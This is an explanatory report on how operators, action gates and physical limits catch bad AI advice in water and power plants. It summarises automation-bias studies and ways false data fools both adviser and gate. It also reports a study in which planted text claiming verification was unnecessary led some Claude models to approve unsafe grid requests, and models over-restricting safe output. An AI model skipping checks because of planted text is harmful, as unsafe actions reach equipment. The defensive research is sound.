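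Psychologists distinguish two errors that people make with automated aids. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the aid didn't report it, as when an operator at the waterworks overlooks a falling chlorine level because the adviser proposed no change. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice without checking it, or despite evidence against it, as when the operator accepts a proposal for too much chlorine.

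An approval step can prevent only errors of commission. If the adviser recommends nothing, the operator has nothing to approve.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 80 students each complete eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. The students had to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watch four gauges and press a button at marked points on a map. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced events and told them how to respond. Skitka describes the experiment in detail in *Automation*, her final report to NASA.

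The aid gave no instruction at six of the 100 events and a wrong one at six others. The researchers told the students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always right.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 at which the aid was silent | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | – |
| Correct responses, out of 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

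Students with the aid missed about 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for students without it. They also followed about 65% of its wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of the students followed all six. Yet they did better overall than students without the aid, because it was usually right. An imperfect adviser can therefore reduce the total number of mistakes and still cause some that people working alone would rarely make.

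The students guessed that about 82% of the aid's instructions were right, when the true figure was 94%, so excessive trust in the aid doesn't fully explain the result. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for a task made more errors of both kinds.

A second experiment tested whether a colleague would help. The 144 students worked alone or in pairs and again faced six silent failures and six wrong instructions. In each pair, one student flew while the other helped watch the instruments and did arithmetic problems that stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. The pairs made about as many errors as the students working alone. Two approvers with other work to do may likewise provide less protection than expected.

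Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in their review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, found errors of omission and commission among beginners and experts, and in individuals and teams. They concluded that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias. They also found that people monitor automation less well when other tasks compete for their attention, as usually happens in a control room.

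### Studies of AI advice

Newer experiments with AI show a similar pattern. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 items from a low-confidence group, 46 of which the AI had answered correctly and 76 incorrectly. Seeing the AI's leading answers made people considerably more accurate on the items it got right, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy on the rest. People who saw the AI's output adopted its wrong answers more often than not. These were general tasks, but they resemble an approver's hardest cases, in which the AI has low confidence and a person has to correct it.

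*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment closer to plant operation. The researchers recruited 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, to handle three faults in a simulated formaldehyde plant, and analysed the results of 87. One group of 21 had filtered alarms and on-screen procedures. Another group of 21 also had an AI system that detected faults early, described the likely consequences and listed steps for recovery.

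In the two simpler faults, the group with AI reacted and recovered faster and performed better overall. In the third, participants had to keep a reactor from overheating for 18 minutes during a flood of alarms. The group with AI acknowledged more alarms but didn't have a significantly lower error rate. With so few people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate benefit. Amazu and colleagues caution against over-reliance on the system in complex situations.

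This experiment compared people with and without AI support. It didn't compare how people responded to right advice and wrong advice, so it provides no estimate of how many bad recommendations a plant operator would catch.

### How far the results carry over

Operators who have run the same plant for years could be better at catching errors than students in a short simulation. They know which readings are plausible and may recognize a strange dose at once. They also face real consequences, follow written procedures and often have more time than a pilot.

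Other differences suggest that operators could do worse than the students. The students met 12 failures in just over an hour, while an operator may see months of good advice before a bad recommendation and so has little reason to stay suspicious. Expertise doesn't fully protect against automation bias either. Besides the evidence in Parasuraman and Manzey's review, Skitka describes a related study in which the bias persisted in two-person crews of pilots. Wrong suggestions from a decision-support system have also made radiologists less accurate at reading mammograms, regardless of their experience.

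Control room operators, like other people, therefore probably check less when a usually reliable aid is also monitoring the system. But none of the experiments above gave deliberately wrong AI advice to experienced plant operators, so a utility can't use the experiments' percentages to estimate how often its own approvers would catch such advice.

### The 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the northeastern United States and Ontario. Operators at FirstEnergy, the Ohio utility where it began, didn't know for more than an hour that their alarm software had failed. None of the software involved was AI in the modern sense. The times below come from the US–Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004).

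| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:15 | The regional coordinator's state estimator stops giving usable results |
| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's alarm software fails |
| 15:05 | A high-voltage line touches a tree and disconnects |
| 15:32 | A second line does the same |
| 15:41 | A third line does the same |
| 15:42 | FirstEnergy's operators show the first signs of realizing that their computer system has a problem |
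| 16:05 | Another major line disconnects, and the failure spreads out of control |

The coordinator's estimator failed because it lacked the correct status of a line that was out of service. An analyst fixed the problem but forgot to turn the estimator's automatic runs back on. A second missing line status then caused more trouble. For most of the afternoon, the coordinator, which should have warned FirstEnergy, had no reliable picture of the network either.

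FirstEnergy's operators took the absence of alarms as a sign that the grid was healthy. Other companies phoned them about problems on the lines, but the operators didn't put these independent reports together in time. Computer staff restarted the failed servers without checking with the operators that the alarms worked again. The task force found that disconnecting about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the final line failed might have prevented the wider blackout.

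This was a very large error of omission. A rule that operators must approve every action wouldn't have helped, because no software was proposing any. The operators needed a clear signal that the alarm software had stopped, so that they wouldn't take the lack of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong. Operators who use an AI adviser need the same kind of signal when it stops working.

### How many wrong actions get through

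A calculation with invented figures shows what approval can achieve when errors are rare and advice is frequent. Suppose the waterworks' adviser makes one recommendation every five minutes, 0.1% of them are wrong, and approvers catch 70% of the wrong ones.

- Recommendations a year: 12 × 24 × 365 = 105,120
- Wrong recommendations: 105,120 × 0.001 = about 105
- Wrong actions that go through: 105 × 0.3 = about 32

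Approval prevents about 73 wrong actions a year, a substantial benefit, but lets through about 32, or one every 11 or 12 days. If the operators caught only 35%, as the students in the first experiment did, about 68 would go through. The harm depends on the size of the errors, since 32 slightly high doses may not matter but a single tenfold dose could.

Two approvers who watch the same screen and trust the same adviser are likely to miss the same errors. The student pairs did no better than individuals, so multiplying the approvers' miss rates would overstate the protection a second person adds. That calculation assumes they catch errors independently. If each caught 70%, only 9% of the errors would get past both, or about nine a year.

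The calculation also shows why refusing is hard. If approvers wrongly rejected 1% of the good recommendations, they would make about 1,050 mistaken refusals a year alongside about 73 justified ones, so about 94% of refusals would be unnecessary. A manager who looked only at that record might urge operators to refuse less often, and the operators would then probably catch fewer real errors.

### When the attacker also controls the screen

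The 70% figure is based on the assumption that a wrong recommendation looks different from a right one. For example, the operator might see that the adviser recommends more chlorine when the water already contains enough. An attacker who also falsifies the operator's readings can remove that difference. False data injection can do this because the altered readings agree with one another.

If the attacker makes a harmful recommendation look exactly like an ordinary good one, approvers will reject it only as often as they reject good ones. In the example, the catch rate falls from 70% to 1%, so nearly all of 20 such recommendations would go through instead of about six. A more careful operator does no better, because checking the recommendation against false readings only makes it look more convincing.

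The 0.1% error rate also no longer applies in an attack, because it describes accidental mistakes spread over a year. An attacker can choose how many false recommendations to send and when to send them, such as during a storm when staff are busy.

The Stuxnet malware deceived operators by recording normal readings and replaying them while it disrupted Iran's centrifuges. If an AI adviser and the operator who checks its advice rely on the same data archive, an attacker who corrupts that archive might mislead both. To tell real data from false, the operator needs evidence the attacker doesn't control.

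### Loss of manual skill

Approval can also become weaker over the years as operators get less practice making decisions themselves. CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when the AI fails, but gives no measurements.

Research on airline pilots suggests which skills are at risk. Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 pilots in a simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). Their instrument scanning and hand flying were rusty but mostly intact. The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that automation usually did for them, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognizing a failed instrument. Waterworks operators who type in every recommended dose may similarly stay good at entering doses but lose the ability to work them out.

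A more recent warning comes from a study of four Polish colonoscopy centres where doctors had started to use AI to spot precancerous growths (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*). In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before the AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres may explain part of the fall.

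### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The strongest case is for separate instruments, but operators have to look at them. The students in the first experiment had perfectly accurate gauges on the same screen as the aid and still followed most of its wrong instructions. In another of Skitka's experiments, 61 students read about a nuclear plant where the computer and the gauges disagreed on whether to shut down the reactor. The text presented both sources equally clearly and stated how reliable each was. These students showed no overall preference for the computer.

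Skitka concludes that people often follow wrong advice because they fail to look for other evidence, not because they see it and dismiss it. A written scenario lacks the workload of a control room, so the difference may be smaller in practice. Still, the result suggests a screen should show an independent chlorine reading beside the proposed dose, and any disagreement between them. This may not protect against an attacker, because both numbers could pass through the same compromised server. An operator with a hand-held test kit can check the water without using the network.

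In the experiment with pairs, adding the word "Verify" to each instruction had no measurable effect, and neither did telling students that they must check every one. Students who were taught about the two kinds of error followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those with ordinary training. The training didn't reduce errors of omission. Training can therefore help an approver catch more wrong instructions, but these students still followed more than 40% of them.

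The evidence for manual drills is indirect. The pilots' results suggest that drills should include diagnosis and decisions as well as handling equipment. At the waterworks, operators could regularly choose the dose with the adviser switched off and later compare their choices with its proposals. Trainers could also plant wrong recommendations in a simulator, with and without false screen readings, and measure how often operators catch them. The measured rate could replace the invented 70%, though it might be too high because operators who know they are in a drill are likely to pay more attention.

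Another approach is to have the person think before seeing the AI's answer. *Capability Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human LLM Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier research that used deliberate friction to make people engage more critically with AI output, but notes that many such methods rely on people to recognize the limits of their own knowledge, which they may fail to do in a field close to their own. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, people who answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the AI's answers showed less sign of over-reliance, but their accuracy stayed close to what it was with no help. Hiding the advice may protect people from its errors but also remove most of its benefits.

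*Beyond Recommendations* (2024) compared single AI recommendations with continuous support throughout the decision, testing both with pilots in a realistic task. The results challenge the usual assumption that an AI aid should centre on a recommendation. At a waterworks, continuous support might mean showing the operator how the water's chlorine demand is changing from hour to hour, so that they have formed a view before the dose needs to change. Both kinds of support would still depend on accurate data.

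Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) found in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. CISA encourages operators to ask for explanations, but calls it an open question whether current techniques are adequate for OT. An explanation can expose a mistake when it names facts the operator can check, such as the analyser reading and the time of the analyser's last calibration. If the reading is false, a clear explanation of how the AI used it may only make the operator more likely to accept a bad dose.

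The case for asking people to approve fewer, more important decisions rests mainly on arithmetic. If the waterworks asked for approval only when a dose would leave its normal range, and this happened five times a day, operators would face 1,825 decisions a year instead of 105,120 and could spend several minutes on each. A study of alarms by Amazu and colleagues provides some indirect support. In its most difficult scenario, participants whose system filtered out less important alarms had a lower error rate than those who saw them all. Filtering made no significant difference to errors in the two simpler scenarios.

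Fewer approvals also mean that no person examines the other 103,295 recommendations. For those, the waterworks would have to keep the old dose or let software release the change. If software released the changes, the AI would directly control the dose within the normal range. The operator would then review the largest changes, and automatic checks would have to catch errors in the rest.

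## Automatic checks before an action is carried out

An operator can study a handful of important recommendations a day, but not one every five minutes. An action gate, software outside the AI, can check the rest and release or block each one before a command reaches the equipment. The simplest gates compare a requested value with fixed limits, as NAMUR's request route does. More capable gates predict how the action would affect the plant and evaluate the result.

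### How a gate decides

At the waterworks, a gate that predicts results would work as follows:

1. The adviser proposes a dose.
2. The gate confirms that the proposal is complete and in the right format.
3. It calculates how much chlorine the water is using up, from the current dose and the analyser reading at the outlet.
4. It subtracts that amount from the proposed dose to predict the chlorine in the water that leaves the works.
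5. It releases the dose if the prediction lies in the safe set, the range of conditions that engineers have judged acceptable. Here the safe set is 1 to 3 milligrams per litre (an invented range).

Rafy gives the release rule for a power grid, and the same rule fits other processes. In slightly simplified notation:

G(x, a) = 1 if a is a valid command and f(x, a) ∈ S; otherwise G(x, a) = 0

Here x is the current condition of the plant, a is the proposed action, f is the model that predicts the result, and S is the safe set. The gate releases the action only if G is 1.

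On an ordinary day, when the water uses up 0.5 milligrams per litre, this gate would refuse a dose of 4 because that would leave 3.5. In the flood described earlier, when the water uses up 1.5, it would allow the necessary dose of 3.5, which a fixed limit of 3 would block. During the flood, it would also refuse a dose of 2.2, which looks normal but would leave only 0.7. Unlike a fixed limit, the gate needs a model and a measurement, and either can be wrong.

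Some actions take time to show their effect, so a gate may have to simulate a whole sequence. *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) describes such a gate for process plants, where language models propose how to recover from a fault. The gate simulates each plan, then uses fixed rules to check it against the plant's operating limits, its interlocks (which block dangerous combinations of equipment states) and what the process can physically do. If the plan fails, the model proposes another, and if no plan passes within a set time, a separate safety system takes over. The tests used only simulations of a mixing unit and a chemical reactor. Each new attempt also gives a flawed gate another chance to approve an unsafe plan.

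### The Simplex architecture

The idea of using simple, trusted software to supervise complex, untrusted software predates today's AI. Engineers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed it in the 1990s as the Simplex architecture. They wanted to help factories that kept outdated control software because a faulty upgrade could stop production. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) gives the example of a line manager who refused an improvement because the last change to the PLC programs had shut down the whole process.

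In a Simplex system, a complex controller normally runs the plant. When a monitor detects signs that the plant is about to leave its safe conditions, a switch gives control to a simpler backup controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes an automatic aviation system that prevents aircraft from hitting the ground. Its backup controller performs one predefined manoeuvre, a roll followed by a pull-up.

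Sha and his co-authors demonstrated Simplex with an upside-down pendulum, which falls over without constant correction. They invited audience members to put any errors they liked into the control software. They reported that these changes could improve the pendulum's control but never make it worse.

The pendulum needs a backup controller because it falls if the software only blocks a bad command. In Rafy's design, the gate blocks the command, reports which limits it would have broken, and passes the decision to an operator or a separately certified controller. This is enough when the grid can safely stay as it is for a while.

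*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains that a simple program can supervise a complicated one because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. For example, a fast sorting program may be too complex to prove correct, but a short program can check whether its output is in order. If it isn't, a slow but proven program can do the sorting. Similarly, calculating what happens when one line opens on a power grid is easier than finding the best switching plan.

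Control commands are harder to check than sorting results because a gate often can't verify that a command is the right one. In Simplex, the gate checks only whether a command would keep the plant within the conditions that the backup controller can handle, and rejects the command if it might not. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, whose complex main flight controller should keep the plane within the range that a simpler controller, based on the older 747's, can handle.

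The Simplex design works only if faults in the complex software can't corrupt the monitor or the backup. *S3A* (2012) used Simplex to defend against malware in the main controller and moved the safety functions to a separate chip. The backup can also be hard to verify in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaced advance verification with checks during operation, so even the backup could be a neural network.

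Engineers still build on Simplex. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) adopts it for systems that contain learned components, because no test or proof before deployment can guarantee that such a system will encounter only situations its designers expected.

### Safety shields for learned controllers

A gate that checks only one step ahead can allow an action that makes harm unavoidable later. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) addresses this problem for controllers that learn by trial and error. Its "shield" either gives the controller a list of safe actions or replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one.

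The paper's example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. When the inlet valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out. To limit wear, the valve must stay open for at least three seconds each time it opens. The tank must never overflow or run dry.

A check that looks only one second ahead would let the valve open at 95 litres, because the tank would then hold at most 97. But the valve has to stay open for two more seconds, and by then the level could reach 101. The shield therefore keeps the valve shut above 93 litres, since three seconds of full inflow can add 6 litres. It also opens the valve when the level gets too low, because a closed valve must stay shut for three seconds, during which up to 3 litres could drain away.

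In terms of the release rule, the shield replaces S with a smaller set, W, which contains only the conditions from which some safe action will always be available, however the surroundings change within the assumed limits. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield blocks an action only when it could lead to a violation under those assumptions. The proof doesn't depend on how the learned controller works, so an operator could replace the controller and keep the shield.

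The proof depends on the assumptions about the tank. If the inflow could reach 3 litres a second, opening the valve at 93 litres could bring the level to 102. The shield also needs an accurate reading of the level, just as a Simplex monitor needs accurate readings of the plant's condition. An attacker who falsifies those readings can defeat either one without changing its software.

### TwinGridShield

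Rafy's August 2026 study tested an action gate called TwinGridShield in a simulation of a power grid with 14 connection points, five generators and 20 branches, such as power lines. The gate predicts how power would flow after a proposed action. It allows the action only if the network stays connected, no line exceeds its rating (the most power it can safely carry), every generator stays within its range, and any cut in customers' supply stays within set limits.

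In the 500 attack trials described earlier, TwinGridShield released none of the 421 unsafe proposals and blocked no safe ones. The unsafe proposals came from a random program rather than a language model. TwinGridShield usually took less than half a millisecond per decision on this small network.

This result confirms that the software followed its own rule, but it is weak evidence about a real grid because Rafy used the same model, data and limits to label the actions and to decide whether to release them. Rafy also proves that such a gate never releases an action that leads outside the safe set, provided that every command passes through the gate, the equipment obeys only released commands, and the model predicts the relevant results exactly.

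The third condition is the hardest to meet. In a separate experiment, Rafy kept the gate's model unchanged but judged each action against a grid with different customer demand or lower line ratings. The table shows the share of unsafe actions that the gate accepted.

| Size of the error | Demand readings wrong by up to this much | True line ratings this far below the model's |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
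| 5% | 1.94% | 10.24% |
| 10% | 4.02% | 16.85% |
| 20% | 5.63% | 30.09% |

Wrong ratings did more damage than wrong demand readings because the rating errors were all in the same direction, while demand readings that were too high partly offset others that were too low. As an invented example, suppose three identical lines supply a town with 180 megawatts. If one is disconnected, the other two must carry 90 megawatts each. A gate that uses a rating of 100 megawatts for each line will allow the action, but if the true rating is 80, both lines will be overloaded.

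The test network had no ratings suited to the experiment, so Rafy assigned them, generally at 35% above the normal flow. The percentages would probably differ on another grid. The simulation also modeled one action at a time and used simplified equations that don't calculate voltage. A gate like this can't detect a danger that its safe set leaves out, such as excess voltage, which was the danger in Xia's solar simulation.

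### A gate with the same false data as the adviser

Errors in a gate's data are especially dangerous when the adviser uses the same data. Suppose the analyser at the waterworks reads 1.5 milligrams per litre too low. With the usual dose of 2.5, the water leaves with 2, but the screen shows 0.5. The adviser calculates that the water is using up 2 milligrams per litre and proposes a dose of 4. The gate makes the same calculation from the same reading, predicts that 2 will remain and releases the dose. The water then leaves with 3.5, above the safe limit of 3.

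Safety engineers call it a common-cause failure when several safeguards fail together because they depend on the same thing. The two programs share such a dependency, so their agreement adds no evidence about the water.

A common cause can quickly outweigh a gate's other errors. The adviser in the earlier calculation made about 105 wrong recommendations a year. If all were unsafe and the gate missed a random 1% of them, about one a year would get through. Now suppose that a tenth of the 105 come from false data that the gate shares, and that it approves 95% of those. About ten more would get through, for a total of 11. Making the gate's calculations perfect would prevent only one of them. (The 1% and the tenth are invented; 95% is the share in Xia's attack.)

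Xia's November 2026 preprint, the source of the solar simulation described earlier, used 1,654 requests to test several ways to reduce such failures. The table compares gates under the attack that used false solar reports, which included 147 unsafe requests. The last column shows each gate's drawback in normal operation.

| Gate | Unsafe requests approved under attack | Safe requests refused without an attack |
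|---|---|---|
| Conventional gate with a test for bad data | 95% | 3% |
| The same, with a safety margin of 0.5% of nominal voltage | 71% | 51% |
| The same, with a margin of 1% | 22% | 100% |
| Asks four solar installations for their voltage again and rechecks the limit | 82% | 18% |
| Compares four independent meters with the state estimate | 58% | 4% |
| Rechecks the limit with four independent meters and a trial step | 3.1% | 22% |

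A wider safety margin, which Rafy suggests for uncertain line ratings, worked poorly here because an attacker who knows the margin can make the false data look just safe enough to pass. The margin that stopped most of the attacks also blocked every safe request.

Querying the solar installations a second time helped little, because the attacker controlled both responses. The independent readings came from household electricity meters, which the attacker in the simulation couldn't alter.

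The refusal rates are high partly because Xia put every safe request within 1% of the voltage limit. Without the trial step, the independent-meter check refused 56% of the safe requests closest to the limit but only 1% of those furthest from it. Reading household meters on demand takes minutes, so a utility could reserve the check for close decisions.

### How to use independent readings

Independent meters helped much more when the gate used their readings to recheck the voltage limit than when it merely compared them with the state estimate. The attacker had to falsify the estimate at only a few points, and the difference there was often small enough to pass for ordinary meter error. The better gate discards the estimated voltage and applies this test at each chosen meter:

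measured voltage + predicted rise ≤ upper limit

Suppose the limit is 105% of nominal voltage and the request would raise the voltage by 1.2 percentage points (all figures except the limit are invented). The false estimate puts the present voltage at 103%, so a conventional gate predicts 104.2% and allows the request. If the household meter reads 104.2%, the independent check predicts 105.4% and blocks it.

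If the gate reads the meters where the estimated voltage is highest, an attacker can lower the estimate at the most dangerous point so that the gate does not read the meter there. With that method, unsafe approvals rose from about 3% to 15%. Xia's gate instead reads the meters where the requested action should raise the voltage most.

Some of the benefit could have come from the stricter gate simply refusing more requests. To test this, Xia gave the same four readings to two gates, each set to refuse about 10% of safe requests. The gate that rechecked the voltage directly approved 8.4% of the unsafe requests under attack. The one that added the readings to its state estimate approved 31.9%. (On the cases used for this comparison, the gates actually refused 15% to 18% of safe requests.)

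The difference arose because the state estimate treated the four true readings as a few more measurements to reconcile with the many false ones. The true readings typically removed only about a sixth of the false shift in voltage. Giving all solar reports much less weight cut the second gate's unsafe approvals to 10.4%, which was not clearly worse than the direct check, but the utility would have to decide in advance which source to distrust. When the attacker controlled only the installations making the request, the reweighted estimate did better than the direct check.

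Xia also tried attacks adapted to each gate. After a fix for a weakness that these attacks had exposed, 20% of unsafe requests got past the independent-meter gate, compared with 78% for the gate that added the readings to its estimate.

The predicted rise can also be wrong if the utility's records are wrong. The gate therefore takes a trial step, applying a quarter or half of the requested change and comparing the measured response with the prediction. When the records listed a solar installation on the wrong phase, the meter check and the trial step together cut unsafe approvals from 42% to 12%. The remaining errors were hard to catch partly because the household meters' phases, though the meters were independent of the attacker, came from the same faulty records.

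All these figures come from one small simulated network. The simulation used snapshots of steady conditions, and all the requests near the limit came from one part of the network. Xia's and Rafy's papers are both single-author preprints, and neither tested a gate on working equipment.

### Whether language models check for themselves

Even without a gate, a capable model might detect false data. Xia tested this with three Claude models, Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, which decided on requests in the same simulation. They could consult the state estimate, predict the effect of a change and read household meters. A simple program that relied on the estimate approved every unsafe request when the solar reports were false. The language models usually read the meters and then reduced, refused or escalated the request. None of their decisions on 174 unsafe requests broke the voltage limit.

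The models could choose whether to check, however, and planted text could discourage them from doing so. When a note claimed that verification wasn't required, Haiku approved two of 29 unsafe requests without reading a meter. Sonnet approved one after reading 12 meters, but none where the voltage would rise most. Opus approved none. An enforced gate with independent meters would have stopped all three approvals.

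The models also restricted solar output more than necessary. With true data, they allowed only 68% to 76% of the extra solar output in safe requests, while the simple program combined with the gate allowed 96%.

In another experiment, Xia gave Haiku and Sonnet the gate as an optional tool. Haiku used it in 93% of runs and Sonnet in all of them. Making it compulsory didn't reduce the number of unsafe results, because the gate had wrongly approved nearly all of the actions that caused them. But in tests with false solar reports, a program that never used the gate voluntarily carried out all 52 unsafe requests when the gate was optional and none when it was compulsory.

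Enforcement therefore matters most when the model is careless or an intruder has taken it over. With a careful model, a utility gains more from improving the evidence the gate relies on. These tests covered one family of models and at most 100 runs per condition, and the attackers didn't adapt to the models' checks.

### How independent a check really is

An automatic check is useful only to the extent that its evidence is independent of the evidence behind the AI's advice. Buying the check from a different company doesn't ensure that independence, even when both companies have accurate data, because separate teams can make mistakes that appear in the same situations.

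In the 1980s, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities independently wrote 27 programs to the same specification, and the researchers ran them on a million realistic inputs. The programs were individually very reliable, but several failed on the same input far more often than chance would predict.

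Figures in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* allow a rough calculation. A program failed on average 0.07% of the time. If failures were independent, at least two programs in a group of three would fail together about 1.5 times in a million. The actual average was about 40 in a million. Three programs were still much more reliable than one, but the extra programs helped far less than they would have if failures were independent.

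Critics blamed the students' methods. Knight and Leveson replied that nobody had shown that better methods would make the failures independent, and that a NASA-led study of 20 other programs had reached the same conclusion. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli add that experiments can't justify the assumption of independence for software that must almost never fail. A utility therefore can't multiply the failure rates of its adviser and its gate to estimate how often both will be wrong.

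It can trace each piece of evidence back to its source. The table shows these sources for an automatic check at the waterworks that requires a second chlorine measurement.

| Second measurement | What it could reveal | What it may still share with the first |
|---|---|---|
| Another reading from the same analyser | A brief communication error | The analyser and its connection |
| A second analyser on the same network | A fault in the first analyser | The server, the calibration supplies and the technician |
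| A hand-held test by an operator | A faulty analyser or false data on the network | Possibly the calibration supplies |

The hand-held test has the least in common with the analyser, but it is the slowest, so the gate might have to hold a large change until an operator enters the result. The entry needs its own protection, because an attacker who changed it would again control both measurements. If no independent reading is available in time, the gate can block the action, or the utility can rely on a physical limit in the equipment, such as a pump too small to deliver a dangerous dose.

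## Safeguards built into the physical process

A physical safeguard is a limit that holds whatever any computer commands. For example, a pump too small to deliver a dangerous dose protects the water even if the AI adviser recommends an overdose and the operator and action gate both let it through. Engineers can design one without predicting whether a bad command will come from an attacker, a faulty sensor, a language model or a typing error. They need to know how much harm the equipment could do at its worst setting, and then restrict the equipment so that this harm is tolerable.

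### Devices that work without a computer

Marszal and McGlone (2019), in *Security PHA Review for Consequence-Based Cybersecurity*, describe the devices that process plants use most often. Engineers invented most of them long before the computer. A spring-loaded relief valve, for example, sits directly on the pipe or vessel it protects. The spring holds a plug shut until the pressure inside pushes harder than the spring. The plug then lifts and the fluid escapes to a safe place.

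| Safeguard | How it works | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Relief valve | Pressure lifts a plug against a spring | Pressure in a pipe or vessel |
| Rupture disc | A thin disc tears at a set pressure, and staff then replace it | Pressure in a pipe or vessel |
| Mechanical overspeed trip | At high speed, a spinning weight moves outwards and releases a latch that cuts off the steam or fuel | Speed of a turbine or engine |
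| Check valve | Flow in the wrong direction pushes the valve shut | Backflow |
| Motor overload relay | Excess current opens a switch in the motor's power supply | Load on a motor |
| Hard-wired interlock | Switches in the power circuit keep one machine off unless another is in a safe state | Dangerous combinations of equipment |
| Size of a pump, tank or pipe | The equipment can't deliver more, or can withstand the worst case | Flow, total quantity or pressure |

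An interlock can also be a few lines of PLC code, but an intruder who reprograms the PLC can delete them. To defeat a hard-wired interlock, someone has to go to the cabinet and change the wiring. Some motor relays and other protective devices now contain microprocessors and network connections, so operators have to check the particular model before relying on it.

### Pump and tank sizes at the waterworks

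Suppose the waterworks buys its chlorine as a solution containing 125 grams per litre. A dose of 2 milligrams of chlorine per litre of water, or 20 kilograms a day, uses 160 litres of solution a day. The usual dose of 2.5 milligrams per litre, which allows for the chlorine that the water uses up, takes 200 litres a day. The pump draws from a 200-litre day tank, which holds about one day's supply. The table compares two pumps the works might have bought (all the equipment sizes are invented).

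| Most the pump can deliver | Highest possible dose | Time to empty a full tank |
|---|---|---|
| 320 litres a day | 4 milligrams per litre | 15 hours |
| 1,600 litres a day | 20 milligrams per litre | 3 hours |

If the adviser wrongly calls for 20 milligrams of chlorine per litre and nobody stops it, the small pump will deliver only 4. The water uses up 0.5 and leaves the works with 3.5. That is above the works' own safe range of 1 to 3, but below the US drinking water limit, a yearly average of 4. The pump also limits the harm if an operator types 25 instead of 2.5, and it can still deliver the dose of 3.5 that the flood required.

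The large pump delivers the full 20 milligrams per litre. The tank runs dry after three hours, when 1,250 cubic metres of water have passed through, an eighth of a day's supply. If that water mixes completely in a reservoir that already holds 5,000 cubic metres at 2 milligrams per litre, the average rises to about 5.5. A small tank therefore limits the total overdose even when the pump is too large, but once it is empty, the water gets no chlorine until someone refills the tank.

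Neither limit is absolute. The pump's maximum is an amount of chlorine per day, so the highest dose it can produce rises as the flow of water falls. If the flow halves at night, the small pump can reach 8 milligrams per litre. A hard-wired interlock that cuts the pump's power when the flow drops too low would reduce this risk. The tank's limit no longer holds if a computer-controlled pump can refill it from a larger store, so staff should refill it by hand.

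### The Oldsmar event

In February 2021, someone used a computer to raise the setting for sodium hydroxide, or lye, at the water treatment plant in Oldsmar, Florida. Waterworks add small doses of this chemical to make water less acidic. The setting went from about 100 parts per million to 11,100 for a few minutes, according to investigators cited by Good Morning America. An operator noticed and reversed the change. ASCE's *Cyberattack on Florida water treatment facility should prompt security assessments* (2021) reports that the city manager, Al Braithwaite, said acidity alarms would have alerted staff in time if the operator had not noticed.

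The county sheriff called it a cyberattack, and the event became a standard example of the danger to small utilities. Two years later, Braithwaite called it a "nonevent" that may have been a mistake by the employee credited with catching it, according to WUSF (2023), a Florida public radio station. He also said the FBI had concluded that the attack didn't happen. In ABC Action News' *FBI and former city manager say Oldsmar cyberattack never happened*, an FBI spokesperson said only that the investigation couldn't confirm a cyberintrusion.

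Who changed the setting matters little for the design of the plant. The control system accepted a value 111 times the normal one, and the two safeguards that officials described were an attentive operator and an alarm. An intruder might have disabled the alarm or altered the operator's screen. A pump that could deliver only twice the normal dose would have limited the concentration to 200 parts per million at the same setting. Soon afterwards, an advisory from CISA, the FBI and other bodies recommended this kind of protection, including small chemical pumps and tanks.

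### Safety instrumented systems and Triton

Guarding against some dangers requires a measurement and a decision, which a spring can't provide. Plants handle many of these dangers with a safety instrumented system. At a pipeline pump station, for example, the system might stop the pumps when the pressure passes a limit, regardless of what the ordinary control system is doing.

These systems often use three sensors and act when two agree, so one faulty sensor cannot block a necessary shutdown or cause a needless one. Many of the valves need electric power to stay in their normal position. If a wire breaks or the power fails, they move to their safe position automatically.

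However, the controller that makes the decision is usually a type of PLC, so an attacker may be able to reprogram it. In 2017, attackers placed malware, later named Triton, on the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The malware could have let them change or disable the safety functions without the operators' knowledge. An apparent error in the attack caused the controllers to shut down the plant, which led investigators to the malware. The attack hurt nobody, and the attackers' final aim remains uncertain.

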